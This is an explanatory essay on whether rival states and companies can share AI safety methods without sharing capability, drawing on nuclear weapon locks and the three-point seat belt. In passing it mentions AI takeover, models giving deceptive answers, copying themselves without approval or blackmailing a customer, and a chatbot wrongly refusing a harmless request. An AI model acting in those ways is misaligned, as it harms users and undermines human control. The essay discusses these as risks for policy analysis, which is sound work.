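# Can AI safety methods be shared with rivals without sharing capability?

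## What it means for a safety feature to be separable

AI safety research produces methods for keeping AI systems from doing harm that their makers did not intend. Whether a state or company can share these methods with a rival without also helping it build more powerful AI is an open question in AI governance. People who write about this question often begin with an example from nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a warhead without authorization. A common explanation is that the lock was separable from the weapon, meaning that understanding the lock taught Soviet engineers nothing about American bombs and did not help them build better ones.

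The motive for sharing safety methods is self-interest, because a rival's accident can harm everyone. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), a Reuters report, describes what could follow if an AI system disrupted the network that controls a country's nuclear forces or started a military cyberattack. Washington or Beijing might then have minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked. A government in that position would be safer if its rival's AI had every existing safeguard, including those invented by the government's own laboratories.

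Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". On that view, the United States would be unwise to share a safety method that also strengthened Chinese systems. The two governments have so far agreed to more modest steps. At their September 2026 summit, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what the American side calls "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan classes these as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that they would not change the balance of AI power. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* goes further, proposing that both sides exchange their best practices for testing models and for reducing the dangers they find, including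 ways of making models do what users intend. Someone would have to decide which of these techniques are safe to share.

### The condition and its three tests

The sharer is the party that gives a safety method, and the recipient is the party that receives it. A safety feature is separable if the sharer can give it to the recipient without revealing or improving the core capability of the system it protects. If sharing the feature also reveals or improves that capability, the feature is entangled. The separability condition is the claim that this distinction alone determines what to share with a rival, so a sharer can safely give away separable features but should keep entangled ones.

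The condition breaks down into three tests.

- The disclosure test: does sharing the feature reveal how the core system works?
- The uplift test: does the feature improve what the recipient's system can do? Any such improvement is capability uplift.
- The fitting test: can the recipient install the feature without help on the core system?

The fitting test matters because a feature that looks harmless on paper may still need months of joint work before it functions in somebody else's system. During that work, the sharer's engineers may have to explain their system, or the recipient may have to reveal one it would rather hide. *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study by Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, examines American attempts to pass nuclear safety technology to rivals. A later review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), concludes from it that complex safety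 technologies require close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, since each side risks exposing sensitive information.

This is easier to see in cars, by comparing the seat belt with automatic emergency braking, which slows a car on its own when an obstacle appears ahead.

A car's seat belt is a separable safety feature. Suppose a carmaker sends a competitor the full drawings of its belt. They show a strap, a buckle and some anchor points, and an engineer couldn't learn anything about the carmaker's engine from them. Adding the belt doesn't make the competitor's car any faster. The belt must be attached to strong points in the frame, but the competitor knows its own frame and can find them without help.

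Emergency braking is much harder to separate. Cameras or radar watch the road, software detects a pedestrian or a stopped truck and estimates the time to impact, and a controller applies the brakes if the driver does not. To explain why this works, the carmaker has to reveal how its software recognizes objects, which may be the most valuable part of its driver-assistance program. The competitor could also use that knowledge for adaptive cruise control and self-driving, so it gains more than safety. The system is also hard to fit to another car, because stopping distance depends on weight, tires and brakes. Software tuned for one model will brake too early or too late in another, so engineers from the two firms may end up studying each other's control systems together.

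The uplift test does not separate two risks, and the difference between them matters more for AI than for cars. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them in its discussion of "capability externalities", the performance gains that some safety techniques bring. Joint safety research might advance the most capable AI anywhere, which is a problem if those advances are dangerous in themselves. It might also help the rival catch up with the leader, even if the leader's own systems gain nothing. A technique that the sharer has used for years can pose only the second risk.

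Separability does not remove every danger. Bucknall and colleagues warn that when two countries build something together, one could plant a backdoor, a hidden way in. Even a fully separable device could contain one. A safety feature that adds no capability may also lead the recipient to take more risks. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organization RAND, raises the concern that "seatbelts and brakes" would help Chinese organizations drive faster and more dangerously.

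### A coded lock and three AI methods

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Without the code, a thief or rogue commander who has physical control of the warhead cannot arm it. The lock does not affect the size of the explosion or the range of the missile. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early models, unlike later and more complex ones, were simple enough that Americans could explain them without revealing sensitive facts about their weapons.

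The AI counterparts are alignment methods, which are meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Three families of these methods often come up in arguments about sharing.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People first compare or score many of the model's answers. Developers then typically train a second model to predict those ratings, and use its predictions to adjust the first model until its answers score better. The model can learn accuracy, courtesy, refusal of dangerous requests, or loyalty to a political doctrine, depending on what the raters reward.

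Interpretability is research that explains a model's behavior by examining its internal computations. A modern AI model is a neural network, a huge set of numbers that no programmer chose by hand, so researchers can't read it the way they read ordinary software. They might instead look for an internal pattern that appears whenever the model handles a particular idea, then alter the pattern and see how the output changes. According to RAND, much of the motivation for this research is assurance, such as evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

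An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model hacking problems to see whether it could assist a cyberattack, or watch how it acts in a simulated job when breaking a rule would be convenient. A model can score low just because the testers prompted it poorly. Serious evaluations therefore include elicitation, which uses prompting, tools or extra training to draw out the model's best performance.

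These methods differ in how closely they resemble the lock. A PAL is a separate device from the explosive it guards, with its own function. RLHF changes the same weights that hold the model's skills, so nobody can identify the safety part and remove it. Interpretability tools and evaluations are more like a lock because they stay outside the model, but they produce information about the core system, which is what the disclosure test concerns.

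### What changes hands

"Sharing a safety method" can mean several things, and the tests may give different results for each. A carmaker that publishes its emergency braking algorithm discloses a great deal. If it sells the same system as a sealed box, it discloses much less, although the buyer's car still gains whatever the system can do. If it lends out the engineers who tuned the system, it may disclose knowledge that was never written down.

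The same distinction applies to AI. In RLHF, the method is to collect ratings, learn to predict them, and adjust the model. The finished system is the trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The knowledge behind both includes how to instruct the raters, which signs show that training is going wrong, and what to try next. Part of this is tacit knowledge, which passes between people working together and which nobody can fully write down.

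A developer can share a model's weights, the procedure used for its safety training, or the know-how to carry out that procedure, and keep the other two. Sharing the weights gives the recipient everything the model can do, however much its safety training contributed. Describing the procedure gives away far less, especially if most of it is already published. It is hardest to judge how much capability the know-how would give away, because a developer who is good at RLHF for safety is probably good at training models in general.

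*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar distinction for the opposite purpose, keeping AI out of the hands of rogue actors. It lists research ideas and chips among the inputs to AI development, and model weights and finished AI systems among the outputs, and it recommends protecting all of them. A government deciding what to share would need to review much the same list.

### From nuclear locks to AI

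Jason Matheny brought the comparison with PALs into American AI policy in 2020, when he called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He was then a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise on AI and defense. Eye on AI (2020), a podcast that interviewed him that May, says his work there dealt with cooperation among allies and partners. By the phrase he meant something that would do for AI what the coded lock did for warheads, without specifying how it would be designed.

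NSCAI cautiously took up the idea in its 2021 final report. The chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommends that the Departments of Defense and Energy fund research into features that would make advanced autonomous weapons harder to misuse, such as standard ways to stop unauthorized people from operating or reprogramming them. It adds that the United States could share these methods with Russia and China "if appropriate", to prevent the weapons from spreading or getting out of control.

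In an endnote to that sentence, the Commission cites the sharing of PALs with the Soviet Union as the precedent, but doubts whether AI has anything comparable. It dates the sharing to the 1970s, while Bucknall and colleagues say the early 1960s. The Commission says a true equivalent would cut the risk of unauthorized or accidental escalation "without simultaneously significantly increasing the military performance of that system". This is a looser version of the uplift test, because "significantly" allows a feature that improves performance a little. The Commission set no figure for how much improvement is too much, and said only that governments would have to consider cooperation case by case.

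A version of the disclosure test appears elsewhere in the chapter, where the Commission asks for technology that could show other countries that a weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive operational details. Neither passage includes anything like the fitting test. The Commission also gave little prominence to the idea of sharing with rivals. The chapter summary on its website keeps the recommendation to fund the research but omits the sentence about Russia and China and the endnote on PALs.

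The Commission was writing about weapons. More recent arguments concern general-purpose models, whose safety training and useful skills come from overlapping work. That overlap makes the doubt in the endnote harder to dismiss.

### Three views on what to share

One view is that rivals should share the safety work that can be separated from capability, and that much of it can be. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, treats safety and performance as two different streams of research, so that states can coordinate on safety while limiting access to performance research. It observes that commercial laboratories are already often willing to publish their safety research on evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious about how cleanly the two can be separated. Still, they think a state could share a technique that reliably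 keeps an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval, provided that the technique lowers global risk and reveals nothing commercially or militarily sensitive.

A second view favors withholding safety methods that are entangled with capability. RAND accepts the PAL precedent and wants American and Chinese experts to keep talking, but holds that many AI safety technologies can also make systems more capable. It considers it safer to avoid technical cooperation and discuss topics such as risk management protocols and incident reporting.

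These two rules can sound alike, but they lead to different decisions when nobody yet knows how much capability sharing a method would give away. Someone who expects most safety work to be separable will want a reason to hold the method back, while someone who expects safety and capability to be entangled in most cases will want a reason to share it.

The remaining view weighs the gain in safety against the gain in capability instead of asking a yes-or-no question. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, imagines an intervention that would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and concludes that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. On a strict reading of the separability condition, by contrast, that intervention fails the uplift test and the sharer should withhold it. The figures are only an illustration, and there is no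 agreed scale for measuring either safety or capability.

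## The case for sharing: early weapon locks and seat belts

People who favor sharing safety methods with rivals can point to two inventions that spread to competitors without obvious harm to the inventor. The Kennedy administration let the Soviet Union learn about coded locks for nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, and Volvo let every other carmaker use its three-point seat belt. Both inventions could be shared without also sharing capability, and defenders of open AI safety research believe the same is true of much alignment work.

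### How the first locks worked

The United States developed PALs mainly because it worried about its allies. Around 1960, American nuclear weapons stood ready at European bases, where pilots from other NATO countries would have flown them to their targets. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, retells the story of one inspection visit in his technical history of the locks. The visitors found an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons, a German or Turkish pilot in the cockpit, and a single 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

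According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy and his national security adviser stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to put locks on them. American officials wanted to prevent an ally from seizing a weapon or a disturbed person from firing one. The Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) outlines an urgent program to fit locks to the weapons in Europe, which Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, drew up that June.

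The early locks required only modest engineering. Bellovin quotes a 1961 memo by Agnew that describes a prototype with two parts joined by a cable. One was a connector placed where a crew could reach it, such as near an access door, and the other was a small decoder deep inside the weapon. The decoder controlled a switch that interrupted the arming circuits. When someone sent the right code through the connector, the switch closed and the crew could arm the weapon. Without the code, the unit that triggers the detonators could not charge. To get around the switch, a thief would have had to take the weapon apart and put it back together.

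The first model to enter service, Category A, followed in 1962. According to a government list on President and the Bomb, an online archive, the lock was used on one type of warhead, the W50 on the Pershing missile, and had a single four-digit code. To unlock the warhead, the crew plugged a portable electronic device into it and entered the code.

This design requires only that the warhead have room for a small box, a path for a cable, and an arming circuit to interrupt. None of these reveals the shape of the explosive charge or the nuclear core.

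Knowing the idea behind the lock would not have helped anyone defeat an American one either. Bellovin observes that scientists anywhere can rediscover the atomic bomb because fission is a natural process, whereas a PAL is an engineered device that can be designed in many ways. A Soviet engineer who heard that the Americans used a coded switch would not know where the switch was or which circuit it interrupted.

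Much about PALs is still classified, but Bellovin finds no evidence that the locks reveal anything about the weapon. If his reconstruction of the design is right, they contain little that is sensitive apart from the protective skin on later models, which ruins the weapon when anyone tries to break through it. The earliest PALs had no such skin. Their designers attached them to the weapon's wiring and soon recognized that a skilled person could wire around them.

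### How the idea reached the Soviet Union

The idea spread through public and academic channels. An article in the *Saturday Evening Post*, a popular American magazine, described it in 1961. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, discussed the locks in a public speech in December 1962. In 1963 Americans and Soviets talked about them in Chicago and at Pugwash, a series of conferences for scientists from both blocs. Speeches and informal talks were well suited to sharing the idea because Soviet officials could take note of them without either government having to negotiate.

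The Americans shared the concept of the weapon lock but not the device itself. The concept was to put a switch in the arming circuit that only a code could close. Thomas Schelling, the Harvard economist and nuclear strategist, remarked that a 12-year-old could grasp it. Soviet engineers could build such a switch from their own parts and install it in their own warheads without Americans present, so neither side had to reveal anything about its weapons.

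Ding, in a study of American nuclear safety assistance, treats this episode as a success and writes that the Soviet Union then adopted its own locks. The evidence that it did so is mixed. Bellovin cites Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, who wrote that the Soviets never had permissive action links (PALs) and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". But Bellovin also cites a memoir by a Soviet general, Anatoli Gribkov, which implies that Soviet weapons had some kind of technical controls at some point. The two accounts may differ partly over what counts as a PAL.

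The dates conflict too. Bellovin dates the first American approach to the Soviet Union to 1971 and says the Soviets were not interested. But he is discussing offers of design details, which go well beyond the idea McNaughton had described nine years earlier. The Soviets could have been uninterested because they had already built their own locks, or because they saw no need for any.

Even if the Soviets did adopt coded locks soon after 1963, it is hard to know how much the sharing contributed. The idea is simple enough for a 12-year-old to grasp, so Soviet engineers could have had it by themselves. They may have found it more useful to learn that the Americans thought the locks worth installing. The US military had long resisted the locks, and accepted them partly because weapons with locks could be spread out more freely in a crisis. A Soviet official who wanted locks could have used that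 example to answer the same objections at home.

These doubts are about how much good the sharing did, and they give no reason to think it harmed the United States. If sharing has almost no downside, a modest benefit is enough to justify it.

### The three-point belt

Volvo gave its rivals a developed seat belt design, not only a concept. Nils Bohlin had worked on ejection seats at Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, before Volvo hired him as a safety engineer in 1958. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* explains that the company was then working with a single diagonal strap that buckled at rib height. In a crash, the buckle could injure the soft organs the belt was supposed to protect. A relative of Volvo's president had died in a road accident partly because of the shortcomings of such a belt, and the president asked Bohlin for something better.

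When a car hits an obstacle, it stops, but the people inside keep moving until something holds them back. Bohlin's belt holds them by the bony parts of the body, with one section across the ribcage and the other across the pelvis. The sections meet at a low anchor point beside the seat, forming a V that points toward the floor, and the belt stays in position under load. An earlier three-point design, the Griswold belt, had a Y shape and protected people less well. Bohlin also wanted wearers to be able to fasten the belt with one hand.

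The belt is independent of the engine, but the car's body has to be strong enough to anchor it. Volvo Cars puts the force that throws an unbelted rear passenger forward in a collision at 3,000 to 5,000 kilograms. Bohlin's 1962 American patent describes a belt that restrains the wearer "independently of the strength of the seat", so the anchor points have to take loads of that kind. Volvo had installed anchor points for front belts as standard since 1957, so its own cars were partly ready when the new belt went on sale in 1959. A competitor might have to strengthen its floor and door pillars first, but it could do so without Volvo's help.

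A patent already discloses an invention, since the inventor has to describe it publicly in exchange for the right to stop others from using it. Volvo gave up that right and, by its own account, immediately made its patent on the three-point seat belt available to all carmakers. Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* explains that Volvo took credit for the design but did not pursue royalties or fees from companies that used it. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* reports that the belt has been credited with saving at least one million people. The belt also helped establish Volvo as a leader in safety. Giving away a safety feature can therefore benefit the giver, provided that buyers or allies notice.

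Making the belt freely available did not get people to use it. Belts were already an old idea, first patented in France in 1903 according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history by the German patent office (DPMA). Customers at first resisted Bohlin's version too, and Volvo ran sled tests and trial crashes to show that it protected people better than the alternatives. It took Volvo until 1967 to persuade buyers that passengers in the back should also wear belts. PALs were also adopted slowly, even inside the United States, which did not finish installing them until 1976, according to Bellovin.

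The seat belt is a good example of a separable feature but a weaker guide to dealing with an adversary. Volvo had no reason to fear a competitor whose drivers survived more crashes, even if some of them then took more risks. A government that helps a hostile state has to consider what that state will do with more dependable weapons or software. The locks are a better precedent for that problem, because American weapons existed to deter the Soviet Union. But the United States did not give away a complete PAL design in the early 1960s, as Volvo did with the belt.

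### Publishing alignment and keeping capabilities private

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, makes the same argument for AI. It predicts that governments will take over development of the most advanced systems from companies, and warns that classified programs are very hard to oversee. It proposes that states keep their capabilities under control but publish their alignment code, training procedures and evaluations in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the results.

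The essay gives the example of American researchers who find a better way to detect deceptive answers from a model, or a training procedure that keeps a model's goals from drifting. If the government classifies the method, other countries will continue with less safe systems, and the risk that one of them loses control of its AI stays the same. If the government publishes it, those countries can make their systems safer, and the United States still has the more capable models. The essay presents this as giving up a very small amount of lead time for a much larger reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

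The proposal is much closer to Volvo's open patent than to McNaughton's speech, because a rival can learn far more from working code and a reproducible training procedure than from a one-sentence idea. The early PALs show that a state can safely share a concept, but they offer less support for publishing everything needed to rebuild a method. The proposal therefore depends heavily on what alignment methods contain.

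Publishing safety methods makes sense only if one country's loss of control over AI would endanger the others. Defenders of sharing have good reason to believe this. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, distinguishes between dangers on which governments' interests conflict, such as cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and the danger of an AI takeover, which no government wants. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports his view that any country with a good way to prevent a takeover would gladly share it with the rest.

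A less dramatic version of this reasoning concerns accidents that cross borders. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and global supply chains. They think the United States can therefore cooperate without trusting China, sharing its most advanced models or slowing its own development. This argument does not assume that AI could take over the world, so it may persuade officials who find Hinton's fears far-fetched.

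The argument depends most on the premise that alignment methods give no competitive advantage. According to the essay, they do not help anyone train bigger models, win wars or build better products, and only help developers keep control of what they build. If that is true, a state has no more reason to hide an alignment method than Volvo had to hide its seat belt design. But the essay includes no test of this premise against any particular method. Showing that a method does not help to train bigger models would not be enough to establish the premise, because a country can also gain by getting more useful work out of the models it already has.

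The essay itself gives a reason to doubt this premise when it warns that AI could free authoritarian rulers from their dependence on human enforcers, who have families and moral limits. A method that makes AI systems do what their developers intend would also make AI enforcers more reliable. A government that received the method would gain something it could use against its own citizens or other countries, even if its models became no smarter.

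Hinton makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he says that making an AI not want to take control away from people is "more or less independent" of making it smarter. He is skeptical of alignment as a general goal, because people disagree about values and no system can match all of them. He wants to share techniques for preventing one specific motive. These would probably add less to a model's usefulness than broad training in following instructions, although Hinton offers no experiment to show this.

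He also suggests that each country set up a research institute with access to its most capable AI. The institute would test whether a technique for removing the desire for control works on that AI, then share the technique and the result with institutes in other countries, without sharing the models. This arrangement addresses a difficulty that seat belts and weapon locks did not present. A method that works on a weak model may fail on a stronger one, so it has to be tested on the systems that governments most want to protect. Hinton did not expect the United States to join while President Trump was in office, but thought that China, some European countries, Singapore and South Korea might begin without it.

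Defenders of open safety research also argue that secrecy has drawbacks. Researchers like to publish, and the essay quotes Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, who expects that government restrictions on publishing would lead a significant number of them to work elsewhere. Outsiders can also find mistakes that a closed team has missed. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the findings. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models* describes the aim as exposing blind spots in each company's internal evaluations. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder, said the industry needed to work out how to set standards for safety and collaboration despite competing for money, staff and users.

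Some of this exchange is becoming routine among companies. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body founded by leading AI developers, describes information sharing as a continuing exchange of findings, threat intelligence and lessons learned that participants offer before anything has gone wrong, and distinguishes it from reporting and responding to incidents. But *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models but did not conclude a deal. Both are American companies under the same laws, and an agreement between an American and a Chinese laboratory would be harder to reach.

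Zhang and Du identify one reason for such reluctance. A developer that reports a failure makes everyone else safer, but it bears the burden alone and may show attackers where it is vulnerable. This matters for the LessWrong essay's proposal, which would require developers to disclose alignment failures and publish the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The essay acknowledges that state agencies would not agree to this voluntarily. It proposes that legislatures compel them, that an independent authority decide what counts as an alignment improvement, and that international inspectors check compliance, as they do for nuclear material.

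Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discusses a proposal to share far more. The proposal, called Plan A, comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls for an arms control agreement between the United States and China. Anything that one AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, would be open to all the others, and the two governments could agree to ban whatever looked too dangerous. The two countries would regulate the most advanced AI jointly, so neither would have to fear that the other would race ahead. This removes much of the reason for guarding capability, so Plan A does not require safety methods to be separable from it. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* is meant for a world without such an agreement, where each side still wants to protect its lead.

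RLHF is an awkward case because it improves both alignment and capability. The essay acknowledges this and places safety methods on a spectrum, with interpretability tools, evaluation benchmarks, monitoring systems and red-teaming results near the end where sharing adds little capability. For mixed methods such as RLHF, it proposes removing the details that matter for capability and, where that is impossible, accepting a small loss.

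This concession contradicts the essay's claim elsewhere that publishing alignment methods has no strategic downside, which cannot be true if some of them also improve a rival's models. The comparison to trading one second for ten minutes is more accurate, because it implies a loss in exchange for a much larger gain. Whether the gain is larger depends on how much capability a rival would get from each method, which the essay does not estimate for RLHF or any other technique.

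## The case against sharing: alignment methods also build capability

Some safety methods also make models more capable, a fact that troubles defenders of sharing and is where opponents begin their case. Karson Elmgren, a researcher who has worked with OpenAI and Georgetown University, sets out the opponents' case in the January 2025 RAND commentary.

### Three routes from safety to capability

Elmgren describes three ways in which a safety method can end up strengthening the recipient.

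- A method can be directly dual use, so that the recipient can turn it to an unwelcome purpose without changing it. RLHF is his example, because it trains a model toward whatever its raters prefer.
- A recipient can repurpose a method. A test of whether a model could assist a cyberattack might become material for training a model to carry one out.
- A safety finding can later inspire better systems. Discoveries in interpretability have in a few cases led to more efficient model designs, which are especially useful to developers who are short of advanced chips.

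A sharer can guard against some of these risks more easily than others. It can recognize in advance that a method is directly dual use and decide whether to share it anyway. It can make repurposing harder by describing how a test works but keeping the questions private. But nobody can screen a research finding for ideas it has not yet inspired. A discovery about how models store information might pass the disclosure, uplift and fitting tests when it is shared, then help someone design a stronger model two years later.

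### Steering methods serve any values

Elmgren's point about RLHF is more about control than skill. He observes that the technique can encourage a model to uphold either freedom and equality or Chinese Communist Party ideology. To switch between them, a developer only has to give the raters different instructions.

The separability condition does not address this problem. A method that made a model perfectly obedient, but no better at programming or physics, would pass the uplift test if the test is read narrowly. Yet it could give an authoritarian government more reliable AI enforcers, so anyone who opposes that government's aims has a reason not to share the method, even if it is completely separable.

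How much China would gain depends on what its developers can already do. A column in Jewish World Review, drawing on an annual report by the research group Concordia AI, says that China's earlier AI regulation emphasized political controls. Chinese companies have therefore had years of practice in making chatbots follow a political line, and American advice on this would probably add little. The column also says that concern in China has moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do, as companies deploy agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Methods for keeping an agent within its instructions would probably be more valuable to Beijing, but they would also do the most to prevent a Chinese agent from causing damage abroad.

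The objection is weaker against methods that only prevent a particular behavior, such as a model copying itself without permission, because they do not favor any ideology.

### When safety is product quality

The same argument applies between companies, where ideology hardly matters. If a programmer asks a chatbot how to kill a frozen computer process and it refuses because it mistakes this for a violent request, the programmer will try another company's product. Training a model to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones counts as safety research, but it also gives customers a better chatbot. The same is true of training a model to understand badly phrased requests. A company that gave these methods to a competitor would be giving away part of what it sells.

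This gives companies a reason to guard improvements that customers notice. Refusals are easy to notice because anyone can put the same question to two chatbots and compare the answers. A company would find it much harder to prove that its model is less likely to blackmail a customer, because such failures are rare. When one does occur, it may put customers off AI in general, which hurts every company in the market. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to share methods that prevent rare disasters, even if they would never share their work on everyday helpfulness.

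### Would rivals find the methods anyway?

The main objection to withholding alignment methods is that capable rivals will soon discover the same methods, so secrecy may only slow them down. Elmgren raises this objection himself and concedes that China's highly skilled researchers will probably find most of what American researchers find.

Events since he wrote have strengthened the objection. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. If one of the Chinese developers publishes a method, the others can use it. Chinese researchers are also doing more safety work of their own. According to Concordia AI, their monthly output of papers on the safety of the most advanced models rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. The number of papers is weak evidence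 of their quality, but the increase suggests that American laboratories will not be the only source of good methods for long.

Rapid rediscovery would weaken the case for sharing as well. If a Chinese laboratory will find a method next month anyway, sharing it today adds only one month of safety.

Elmgren replies that a technical lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. This was a guess in January 2025, but by late 2026 there was evidence about both the speed of progress and the length of the lead.

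### How fast AI research is moving

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of Anthropic in which a small METR team reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

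The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole.

Faster progress makes each month of a lead worth more. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, always four months behind. At the old pace, it lacks four months' worth of improvements. If both sides double their pace and the delay stays the same, it lacks improvements that would once have taken eight months. At 1.4 times the old pace, the missing improvements would once have taken a little under six months.

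The advantage could grow further if better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A rival three months behind at that point could face a much larger capability gap than a three-month delay implies today.

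The METR study also supports Elmgren's broader worry about entanglement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. METR had gathered this evidence to judge a risk, but Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

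### How long the American lead is

Estimates of the lead vary with the choice of test. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI included private tests, which are harder for developers to prepare for. On a public science test, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and the best American model 96 percent. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. That same month, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), Stanford University's annual survey put the performance gap at 2.7 percent.

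The gap looked smaller still in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests, and contradicted estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that the model is still at least four months behind, and more likely six. He acknowledges that the lag is shorter than before, but adds that more now happens in each month.

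Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far a later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, lagged behind proprietary models. A publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score 64 days before Moonshot released the weights in November, and by December 3 the delay had grown to 93 days. These figures are exact, but rankings can change with the tests used. 祁 (2026), an AI entrepreneur, notes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American AI models ahead again?") that a Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on one index, then fell to 12th when the index adopted harder and less public tests.

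Apart from the Stanford percentage, most of these estimates put the lead at two to eight months. The actual lead may be longer, because the estimates are based on public models and laboratories may have stronger private ones. The lead has also shortened, though it has not necessarily become less valuable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites a British government estimate that models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. The midpoint of the range therefore fell from eight months to five and a half. If progress became 1.4 times as fast over the same period, five and a half months would now bring nearly as much improvement as eight months did then.

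Elmgren was therefore right that a lead of months could become more valuable. But he also needs to show that withholding alignment methods would preserve that lead, and he cannot do so with estimates of the total gap. Sharing a method that would save a Chinese laboratory two days of work would barely affect a three-month lead, while sharing one that would save six weeks would halve it.

China may gain more capability through other channels than through shared alignment research. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI capability into what it produces at home and what it obtains from the United States. What it obtains includes smuggled chips, the results of espionage, and gains from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They think distillation deserves particular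 attention because it plausibly contributes a lot and the United States could do something about it. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher if an American company built one soon. Refusing to discuss alignment with Chinese scientists would not close any of these channels.

Faster research may also shorten the delay before rivals rediscover a method. By Raschka's measure, Chinese researchers can already use a model about as good as the best public American model from three months earlier, and they can use it for alignment research too.

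### Keeping to non-technical exchange

These worries lead Elmgren to prefer non-technical exchange. Officials could compare their frameworks for managing risk and discuss "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises a specific precaution if its model reaches a specific level of danger. They could also try to agree on red lines, the points at which a model's abilities or behavior call for greater concern. These talks might still encourage China to take more risks with AI, but they would be less likely to reveal how American models work.

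The United States could learn from them as well. When Elmgren wrote, all three of China's regulations on AI required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing the idea. Regular meetings would also build relationships that deeper cooperation might need later. Elmgren noted that China had no official equivalent of the US AI Safety Institute, but did not think this should prevent contact. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a counterpart that emerged soon afterward, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It brings together leading experts, but *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, 2025) cautions that it faces obstacles in turning its ambitions into influence.

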